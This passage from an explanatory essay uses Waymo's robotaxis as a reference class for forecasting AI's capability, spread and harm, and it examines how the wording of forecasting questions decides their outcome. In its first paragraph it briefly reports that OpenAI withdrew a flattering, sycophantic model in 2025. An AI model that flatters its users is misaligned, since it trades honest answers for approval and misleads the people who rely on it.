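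Developers can also withdraw faulty software, as OpenAI did with its flattering model in 2025. A robotaxi company controls its fleet's software too, so this is a smaller difference between chatbots and cars than it seems. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market the same day. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company had resumed them only in July, after an earlier suspension and recall over construction zones, and its fix apparently didn't fully work.

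The most serious objection is that developers release many models without the evidence a robotaxi company would need. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected them. They say this use was fortunately not highly consequential. But people also ask general chatbots about medicines and suicide. No regulator has to approve those uses first, so a chatbot can spread as quickly as a low-risk product and then turn out to have high-risk users.

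Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works best where a company or regulator can hold a product back until someone has shown it is safe. They say governments can and must regulate new high-risk uses as they appear, but a forecaster can't assume that governments will do so in time. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its overall impact.

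### Capability, use and harm need separate forecasts

"AI is advancing quickly" can mean that systems are becoming more capable, that more people are using them, or that they will soon do more harm. A forecaster who uses self-driving as a reference class has to decide which of these to predict.

Progress in self-driving is a weak guide to the capabilities of language models. Even within METR's comparison, AI's performance on software tasks improved several times faster than Tesla's system, and its performance at operating a computer grew quickly from a much lower level. Driving is a better guide to robots, which also have to cope with cluttered surroundings and can't practise freely among people. Forecasters can also learn from driving not to treat a good demonstration of any technology as a nearly finished product.

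Self-driving cars are most useful for predicting how fast AI will spread in jobs where an error can injure someone immediately and the AI needs permission to operate. A robot that works beside hospital patients is a good example. For a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, the spread of earlier websites and apps is probably a better guide. Forecasters also need to define "spread". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

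Total harm can rise while a product gets safer, if people use it more. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, although the company reports that its crashes per million miles have fallen each year since 2023. If use grows tenfold while the harm rate halves, total harm grows fivefold, not counting any harm the product prevents. Forecasters can't yet do this calculation for chatbots, because nobody knows their harm rate.

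### How the wording of a question decides the forecast

Forecasting websites need *resolution criteria*, which are rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. One such site, Metaculus, had a question on when AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity", with criteria based on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the definition too weak to be informative about AI's effects. Exam scores make the question easier to settle, but a system could pass the exams without being able to do a lawyer's or an engineer's job.

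Wording can affect how a forecasting question resolves, even when the question asks for a plain number. FutureSearch asked what weekly ride figure Waymo or its parent, Alphabet, would *report* with its results for the last quarter of 2026. The median forecast was 650,000, but the forecast allows for the possibility that the company will just repeat "over half a million". In that case, the question could resolve near 500,000 even if Waymo were giving 700,000 rides a week.

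Questions about deaths are even more sensitive. Suppose forecasters have to predict whether a driverless Waymo will be involved in a fatal crash next year. At 6 million miles a week, the fleet would drive about 312 million miles. Human drivers on the streets in the IIHS study would average about seven fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's rate were a fifth of theirs, its fleet would average 1.4, and the chance of at least one would still be about 75 percent. A "yes" would therefore be likely even for a fleet much safer than human drivers, and the other driver might be at fault.

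If the question is instead whether "AI" will cause a death, the criteria must also specify which systems and what kind of proof count. The table applies three possible wordings to a robotaxi and a chatbot.

| Possible wording | A fatal robotaxi crash | A suicide after months of chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is involved in a death" | Counts, whoever was at fault | Counts if somebody discovers the conversations |
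| "An official investigation or court finds that AI caused a death" | Counts only if the finding blames the car's software | Counts only if the finding blames the chatbot, perhaps years later |
| "A single AI failure kills at least 100 people" | One crash would almost never be enough | One death would not be enough |

Under the broadest wording, ordinary car crashes could settle the question before anything the forecasters had in mind happened. The wording about 100 deaths excludes ordinary crashes, but if one faulty update caused 100 deaths in separate crashes or conversations, some forecasters would call that a single failure and others would count 100. The question's writer can prevent both problems by stating in advance whether vehicle crashes count, whether driver assistance counts as AI, and whether deaths with a common cause can be added together.
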